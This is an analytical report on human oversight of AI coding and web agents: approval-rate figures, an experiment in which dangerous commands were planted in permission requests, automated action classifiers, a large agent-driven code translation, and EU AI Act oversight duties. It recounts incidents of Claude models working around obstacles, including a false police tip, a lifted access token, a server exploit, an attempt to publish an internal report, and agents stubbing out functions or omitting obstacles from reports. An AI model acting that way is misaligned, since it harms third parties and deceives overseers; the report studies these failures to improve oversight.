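Someone watching the work may still miss a problem, because each step may look normal. In another case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Programmers often post to such sites, so to notice the problem, the user would have had to remember, perhaps an hour into the session, that this report was internal. An automated check stopped Claude in both cases.

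A review at the end comes too late to prevent actions the agent can't undo, such as sending a message or deleting a database. The user may also miss a step the agent skipped, because the finished work may not show that anything is missing. This makes omission errors more likely, and none of the NASA briefings reduced those.

### How often users say yes

Anthropic published figures on its own users in August 2026:

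| Behaviour in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Users approve a permission request | 97% |
| Users reject a proposed plan | 39% |
| Sessions start with permission checks switched off | 25% |
| Users have at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands automatically | 49.5% |

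Many of those rules are broad enough to let almost any command through. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier approval rate of 93 per cent from Anthropic, so the rate may have risen.

People who approve 97 per cent of commands aren't necessarily careless, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 per cent of commands were harmless. The figure for plans is more informative, because people who reject more than a third of plans don't approve everything. They may find plans easier to judge because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and they know what they wanted. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have found a mistake.

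To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check that examines each action before it runs blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

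The testers added little to the check. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the check let through. Requiring approval as well as the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but would have interrupted people for every command.

The testers worked in an environment made for the study, and a developer whose own database is at risk may review commands more carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the check blocks safe ones. Still, the gap is so wide that better-motivated reviewers would probably not close it.

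Training would probably not close the gap either. The testers missed 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. If a briefing cut that by a third, as the best NASA briefing did for wrong directives, they would still miss about 57 per cent. The decline during a session is even harder to train away, because it looks like approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop reading the requests. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, and approving every action can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, so many users would pass the fiftieth request within a day or two.

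Permission requests have the same weakness as the word "Verify" in the NASA simulator, because a request that appears before every command doesn't show which commands are risky. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for most individual users and small teams. In this setup, called auto mode, actions go ahead unless the check classifies them as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude goes back to asking for approval each time.

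At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions include a block, so users have a reason to read a request when one appears. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

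### Whether experienced users oversee less

People let an agent do more without approving each action as they get used to it. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent run for long periods and stepping in when something seems unusual.

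Interruptions could rise even if users paid less attention than before, so the rise doesn't show that their oversight is different rather than weaker. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but once approval is automatic, interrupting is the main way left to stop it. The counts also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, and some may have only wanted to add a detail.

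The figures also don't show that experience changed users. People who go on to complete 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start. Anthropic points out that users had to approve each action by default at the time, so some of the shift may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

Experienced users seem to check individual actions less and the general course of the work more. If the testers' results generalize, these users lose little by checking fewer actions, because people who keep answering approval requests soon catch only about one in 20 dangerous commands. How much they benefit from watching the overall work depends on how well they choose where to look.

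Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who deliberately chooses when to approve Claude's actions. He runs three or four sessions side by side without approving actions and checks on them when he needs to. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches back to approving actions and checks each review before it goes out. A company's success story about its own product is weak evidence of how most people behave, but Kai's rule of saving his attention for work that affects other people is a sensible one to teach.

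### A million lines in eleven days

Reviewing the result is practical only if a person can get through it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and directed the translation, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The Zig version had 535,496 lines and the work took 11 days, so one engineer oversaw the translation of about 48,700 lines a day.

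SmartBear, a company that makes code-review software, advises reviewers to read no more than 500 lines an hour. At that speed, one day's share of the old program would take 97 hours to read, or 12 people working eight hours each. The new code was longer, adding just over a million lines, so reading it as fast as it was written would have taken about 23 people. A reader ten times as fast would still have needed 18 hours for each day's output. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take more than two and a half hours to read at 500 lines an hour.

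One person could read the whole million lines in roughly a year. That could be reasonable for a program with 22 million downloads a month, and it is less than the three engineer-years Sumner thinks translating it by hand would have taken. But it would cancel most of the time savings that were the reason for using agents.

Sumner relied mainly on other kinds of checking. Bun already had a large set of automated tests, written in a third language, so they could also run on the new version. They made over a million checks of the program's behavior. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects several common kinds of memory error. Two further copies of Claude also reviewed each change before it went in. They saw only the change, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume that it was wrong.

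Sumner read part of the code himself, with the old and new versions side by side, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. Before accepting the new version, he confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped them.

The translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team had fixed by July, and it fixed 128 bugs in the old version. That is a good record for a million lines, although the count excludes faults nobody has found. One of the 19 shows how tests can miss a fault. A line of code both did a necessary job and checked the result. Rust removes such checks from the public version, and here it removed the job as well, so the feature worked in the debugging version but failed for some users.

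The tests deserve more trust than the reviewing agents, because copies of the same model may overlook the same mistake, while most of the tests came from a standard set that existed before the agents started. That made them an independent check, like the gauges in the NASA experiments, which were always right. A translation is unusually easy to test because the old program defines what the new one should do. A company that asks an agent to design something new has no such reference, and if the agent also writes the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both the design and the tests.

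### Harm to people outside the conversation

The Bun team could decide how much risk to take with its own program, but other people have no say in the risks an agent's user takes on their behalf, and may not know an agent is involved.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October.

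The police called the delay of over two months "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days, most of that time, to notice what the model had done. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, where a spam label had kept it from going further and so protected the investigation. Training the victim's family or the detectives to use AI could not have protected them, because none of them was using it.

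A better-trained user might still have prevented the false tip by writing better instructions. Anthropic told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Even people at one of the leading AI developers left this gap, though it is easy to see afterwards. Anyone who lists forbidden actions has to foresee them, and an agent browsing random web pages will meet situations that its user did not imagine.

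The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Some involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies. In one of these, an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project when the model took an access token, a kind of digital key, from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran its own commands there.

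Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not state how many incidents it had found or in what share of runs they occurred, so the cases show that such actions happen but not how common they are.

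A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does give a rate, though for a much more dangerous kind of task. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. It had left the internet connected, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An office worker's agent has no instructions to attack anything, so there is no reason to expect it to misbehave in a fifth of its tasks. But specialists in testing AI set up this exercise, and its effects still reached outside the simulation.

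Persistence also weakens the user's incentive to check. Users who weigh the effort of checking against only their own losses will ignore the agency's fee or the detectives' time. In the database case, the workaround even helps the user, who gets the data sooner and for free. Kai's habit of reviewing whatever reaches other teams gives some protection, but his colleagues can complain to him if he stops, whereas a stranger whose website an agent has misused may never find out whose agent it was.

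Training could teach users to care about such effects, and an employer could hold them responsible, but neither helps when the user doesn't see the action. Anthropic responded with measures that work even if nobody is watching. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, built an automated tool that blocked every case in the report when tested on them, and began to change how it trains its models. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also conceded that it cannot, for now, rely on alignment training alone.

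### What an agent leaves out of its report

Users who do not watch every action depend on the agent's account of its work. An agent may hide something, as some did with a code change in Anthropic's simulations. It may simply fail to mention that a missing file, for example, blocked part of the work.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to add up a year's sales from 12 monthly files, but the October file is missing. Each month brings in about £100,000. In a complete report, the agent would give a total of £1.1 million and say that it excludes October. In an incomplete report, the agent would present the same figure as the year's sales. The owner could read the incomplete report many times without finding the mistake, because £1.1 million is a plausible total. They would have to count the files or compare the figure with their bank statements to catch it.

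A course could teach people to do that and to ask the agent which steps it couldn't complete, although asking helps only if the agent answers truthfully. These habits are useful for important work, but a user who independently reconstructs every result gains little from using an agent.

A standing instruction for the agent to list everything it skipped or could not find might do more. If the developer gave this instruction, it would help even users who would never think to ask. Otherwise, a skilled user could give it at the start of a task. As with the lessons on sycophancy, the useful skill is changing what the model produces, because users cannot weigh an obstacle that is missing from the agent's report.

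A new version of an agent might take fewer improper actions but also mention fewer of the obstacles it meets. People check a system less when it seldom gives them trouble, so they may trust the new version more just as its reports become less complete. The new version might still be safer overall, but users who judge it by its reports could not tell how much of the improvement they see comes from the agent reporting fewer problems rather than having fewer.

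### What skilled users can still check

Some of an agent's work is easy to check, such as a program with good tests or a calculation with a known total. A user can also judge a plan before the agent starts, or have the agent work on a copy of the data so that mistakes are reversible. These methods take about the same effort whether the agent writes 100 lines or a million.

Checking a random sample works for large batches of similar items. If an agent has labelled 10,000 invoices and 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, someone who checks 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If only one label in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an agent has misunderstood the job, but it will usually miss rare mistakes. People can learn this distinction in an afternoon and use it to judge when they need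 a different safeguard.

Sumner's account best illustrates what skill adds. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the old language should translate into the new one. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. When he asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, some of them replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but didn't do the work. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

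He found the fault by monitoring the agents' work, and corrected it once for all of them instead of repairing each function by hand. Willison (2026), a software developer, called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". But the project is a single success by the person who wrote the first version of Bun, using a model that was not yet public. Someone who had taken a course on AI agents but did not know the program might have missed the stand-ins. Among the radiologists who received wrong suggestions, skill at the task itself also gave some protection.

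None of the studies described here compared people trained to supervise agents with people who had no training. The figures on experienced Claude Code users come closest, but they reflect practice rather than instruction, and they show how often users interrupted the agent, which doesn't tell us how many errors they caught. The 1,053 testers were not split into trained and untrained groups, so their results show how poorly people review commands but not whether they could learn to do better.

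Anthropic's method could be used to train users as well as test them. Since the dangerous commands existed only as text on the screen, a developer could insert them into ordinary sessions and tell users immediately when they had approved one. The Berlin experiments suggest that people would get better at spotting the kinds of command they had practised with. But the hospital employees who received simulated phishing emails had similar practice, and it lowered their failure rate by only about 2 percentage points. In a convincing trial, the developer would train a random half of an agent's users this way, wait a few weeks and then test all the users on kinds of command that were not in the training. The developer would also have to count the safe commands that users refused.

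## What the EU AI Act asks of users, deployers and developers

Anthropic decided for itself how far Claude Code should rely on its users' approval, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 limits that freedom for AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as primarily product safety legislation. The Act treats human error much as medical device law does, requiring developers to make the system as safe as they reasonably can before they rely on informed users. As of December 2026, that part of the Act does not yet apply, but employers and developers must already support their staff's AI literacy.

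### Who has to do what

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. The provider, usually the developer, puts an AI system on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses it at work. The strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, marking exams, assessing credit and policing, as well as AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices.

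| Who | Duty | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and deployers of any AI system | Support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate AI for them | 4 | 2 February 2025 |
| Developers of high-risk systems | Reduce risks by design, control what remains, then inform and, where appropriate, train deployers | 9 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Developers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 14 | Same dates |
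| Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent, trained overseers with the authority to act | 26 | Same dates |

The Act places no duties on people who use a chatbot at home, and it does not require anyone to train them. Everyday chatbots and programming agents usually fall outside the high-risk categories, so Articles 9, 14 and 26 would do little about a chatbot that flatters its user in a quarrel. The Act has separate rules for the large models behind such products.

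Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text, an overseer must be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, but the wording doesn't require that they succeed in resisting it. In the NASA experiments, explaining the bias to students reduced only their commission errors, and no briefing helped professional pilots.

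Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is the right thing to require. They argue that a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause automation bias, and that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address these causes.

Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly accepts 40 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16 per cent get past both. But if the same lookalikes fool both people, the figure could stay close to 40 per cent. In the NASA simulator, pairs of students did no better than individuals, though they worked side by side rather than checking separately. Police and border authorities may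 skip the second check where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or rights at risk. According to RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator, the developer supplies the tools for oversight and the deployer assigns people to use them.

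This division makes sense because the developer knows the system and the deployer knows the workplace. But it can leave gaps. A developer may design a good review screen for someone who handles 20 cases a day, and a deployer may then give that person 200. Neither article limits workload, though a regulator could treat a manageable workload as part of the "support" that deployers must provide. In Anthropic's test, people reviewing commands refused fewer dangerous ones as a session went on, although their competence and authority had not changed.

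### Why design comes before training

Schuett's *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies Article 9 as the Act's key provision on managing risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, developers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

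Suppose a hiring tool gives low scores to applicants who took time off work to raise children. The developer should first change the model so that a career gap no longer lowers the score. If some of the effect remains, the developer could have the tool withhold scores for these applicants and send their files to a recruiter. The developer should rely on warning recruiters about the weakness and teaching them to correct for it only after taking these steps.

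The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation contains almost the same three steps and explicitly requires manufacturers to follow them in order of priority. Article 9 of the AI Act only implies that order, by reserving controls for risks that design could not eliminate. A developer might therefore argue that a costly redesign was not "technically feasible" and go straight to the warning. The Act also allows some risk to remain if it is "judged to be acceptable", and the developer is the first to make that judgement.

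Workplace safety has a longer ranking, with five levels, called the hierarchy of controls. An employer should remove a hazard if possible, or else replace it with something less dangerous, then shield people from it, then change how they work, which includes training them, and finally give them protective equipment. A factory with a deafening machine could buy a quieter one or build an enclosure around it before relying on shorter shifts, training and ear defenders.

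Such rankings exist mainly because safeguards that depend on people require them to act correctly every time. A worker who meets a hazard ten times a day for 200 days a year, and handles it correctly 99 per cent of the time, will still make 20 mistakes a year. A fixed guard can fail too, but not from fatigue or distraction. It also protects a temporary worker who missed the training, and an inspector can see whether it is in place.

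Another reason is that a warning costs the developer almost nothing but takes up the user's time and attention. Without a rule, a developer may choose the warning even when a redesign would be less of a burden overall. Boeing had such an incentive with the 737 MAX, because it wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training yet relied on pilots to contain a fault.

Design may not always reduce harm more than training. When the aid gave wrong directives, the best NASA briefing helped students about as much as partly repairing the aid would have. The rankings also come from fields in which engineers can usually identify a hazard and remove it. Developers don't know all the ways a language model can fail, and making it more cautious may make it less useful. The rankings are a sensible default when a dependable repair exists, but they don't justify delaying training when none does.

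Article 9 also requires developers to consider what knowledge and training they can expect deployers to have. A developer who sells a diagnostic tool to small clinics should therefore not assume that a specialist will review every result. The provision should also lead developers to examine assumptions like the one that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure within four seconds.

### What applies in December 2026

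The literacy duty is the only one of the four that already applies. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The lawmakers said that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

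The National Law Review reports that enforcement of the literacy duty was due to begin on 3 August 2026, so the stricter version disappeared a week before authorities could enforce it. The change may make little practical difference, however. Even under the old wording, the *EU Commission AI literacy questions and answers* explained that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew, so the duty to ensure sufficient knowledge was already close to a duty to offer some training.

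The Omnibus postponed the main requirements of Articles 9, 14 and 26 without changing them. For high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that developers lacked technical standards to follow in order to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management.

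Many systems will remain exempt even after those dates. A developer that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market beforehand can keep selling the same model, and the new duties apply only if the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives developers a reason to leave a flawed system alone, since a thorough redesign would bring it under the full rules. The effect may be limited because most AI products change often, and a developer that never updates its product will lose customers.

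The timetable reverses Article 9's order of design before training. Organisations already have to support training, but the general duty to design high-risk systems safely won't apply for at least another year. Other protections apply in the meantime. For example, the medical-device regulation already covers AI that counts as a medical device, so its makers have to put design first now. But an employer that uses AI to sort job applications will have had to train its staff for more than a year before Article 9 requires the developer to reduce the tool's errors.

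### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, doubts that oversight duties will protect people even when those duties apply. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. He argues that these policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they cannot. People follow wrong advice from algorithms, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases.

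More seriously, Green argues that such rules can make matters worse. If an agency wants to use an unreliable algorithm to decide who gets benefits, the promise that an official will review each decision makes the plan look safe. The agency may then adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. When the system makes a mistake, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who approved it.

Several experiments described earlier support the first part of his argument. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and physicians with 20 hours of AI lessons did much worse when the advice contained errors. But "cannot" is too strong as a general rule. Most students in the largest Berlin experiment rejected a false diagnosis, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did. Whether people can oversee a system depends on the task, the evidence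 they can see and how good the system is.

Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it concerns what an agency would have done without the rule. It fits the history of the 737 MAX, which airlines kept flying after the first crash partly because regulators trusted pilots to follow a procedure. The claim is a weaker objection to a law that doesn't let an organisation use human review as an excuse. The law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if a person is involved. The developer still has to meet the design requirements.

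Supporters of oversight can also reply that it has purposes other than catching errors. It gives people affected by a decision somebody to question, and they often have information the system lacks. An applicant who has lost a benefit can show an official that the recorded income is wrong, so the official doesn't have to find the error alone. EU data protection law already gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision in many cases where a significant decision about them is fully automated.

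This reply is a better argument for having a person hear complaints than for having one approve every decision. An office could leave routine decisions to the system and use the time saved to hear appeals. But appeals protect only people who know that something has gone wrong and have the energy to complain. Someone whose job application never reached a recruiter may not know there is anything to contest.

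The best reply is that an organisation can test oversight before relying on it. Green recommends something similar. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. He would then require public review and approval before the system is used. His argument is therefore compatible with human oversight where there is good evidence that it works.

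### Training records or errors caught

Official guidance on the literacy duty requires little evidence that training works. *AI literacy*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that organisations do not need certificates, standard courses or an AI officer. It recommends that they record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who took part. It also suggests regularly evaluating whether the training met its objectives, but each organisation can choose those objectives. If harm results, a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, so employers have a further reason to keep records.

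An office can have perfect training records even if its oversight fails. Suppose that every caseworker in a benefits office has finished the course. The office then tests them with 1,000 past cases, 40 of which contain a planted wrong recommendation. The caseworkers reverse 12 of the wrong recommendations and 48 of the 960 right ones. They catch only 30 per cent of the errors and overturn four right recommendations for each wrong one they correct.

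An organisation that has a person overseeing its AI must still meet the literacy duty. According to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), the Commission considers literacy even more important for people who oversee AI, since they need to understand it to provide "genuine oversight". But the guidance sets no minimum share of errors that a person must catch for the oversight to be genuine.

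Article 14 offers a better basis for demanding results, because it requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. Article 9 requires developers to test these systems for compliance with the Act, using measures and thresholds that they set in advance. Together, the two articles could be read to oblige a developer to show that typical overseers catch a stated share of errors. No court has confirmed this reading, and a developer might argue that a stop button and a paragraph about automation bias are enough. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, which would make the developer's argument harder to defend.

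Other industries already test people in this way. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and shows screeners whether they spotted them. EU aviation rules set requirements for these programs. Makers of medical devices have typical users try a device before it goes on sale, and the US Food and Drug Administration recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. A test of that size can expose a confusing design, but it is too small to establish a low failure rate, because the true rate could be as high as 18 per cent even if all 15 people succeed.

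The logs that deployers must keep would help an authority judge oversight, but approval rates alone would not be enough, because a high rate can reflect either a reliable system or a careless overseer. To tell which, the authority needs cases where the correct recommendation is known. It has to count the correct recommendations that overseers reject as well as the wrong ones they approve, or an office could score well by rejecting nearly everything.

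There has been little enforcement so far. Penalties for most employers depend on national law. The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office fine the developers it supervises for breaking any provision that applies to them, which would include the literacy duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents involving the conduct of AI systems.

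### A British law that does not rely on a supervisor

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is coming into force in stages, divides responsibility differently. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene immediately. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for most offences arising from how it drives. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible for how the car behaves. The person must still take over if the car signals them to, but it has to give them enough time.

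The British law thus doesn't rely on constant supervision to make a car safe, whereas the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to supervise every high-risk system. The British approach prevents a company from selling a car as self-driving and then blaming the passenger for not paying attention. It depends on a standard that the system can meet alone, which the British law sets by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. Regulators would find it much harder to write such a standard for a chatbot that gives advice on any subject.
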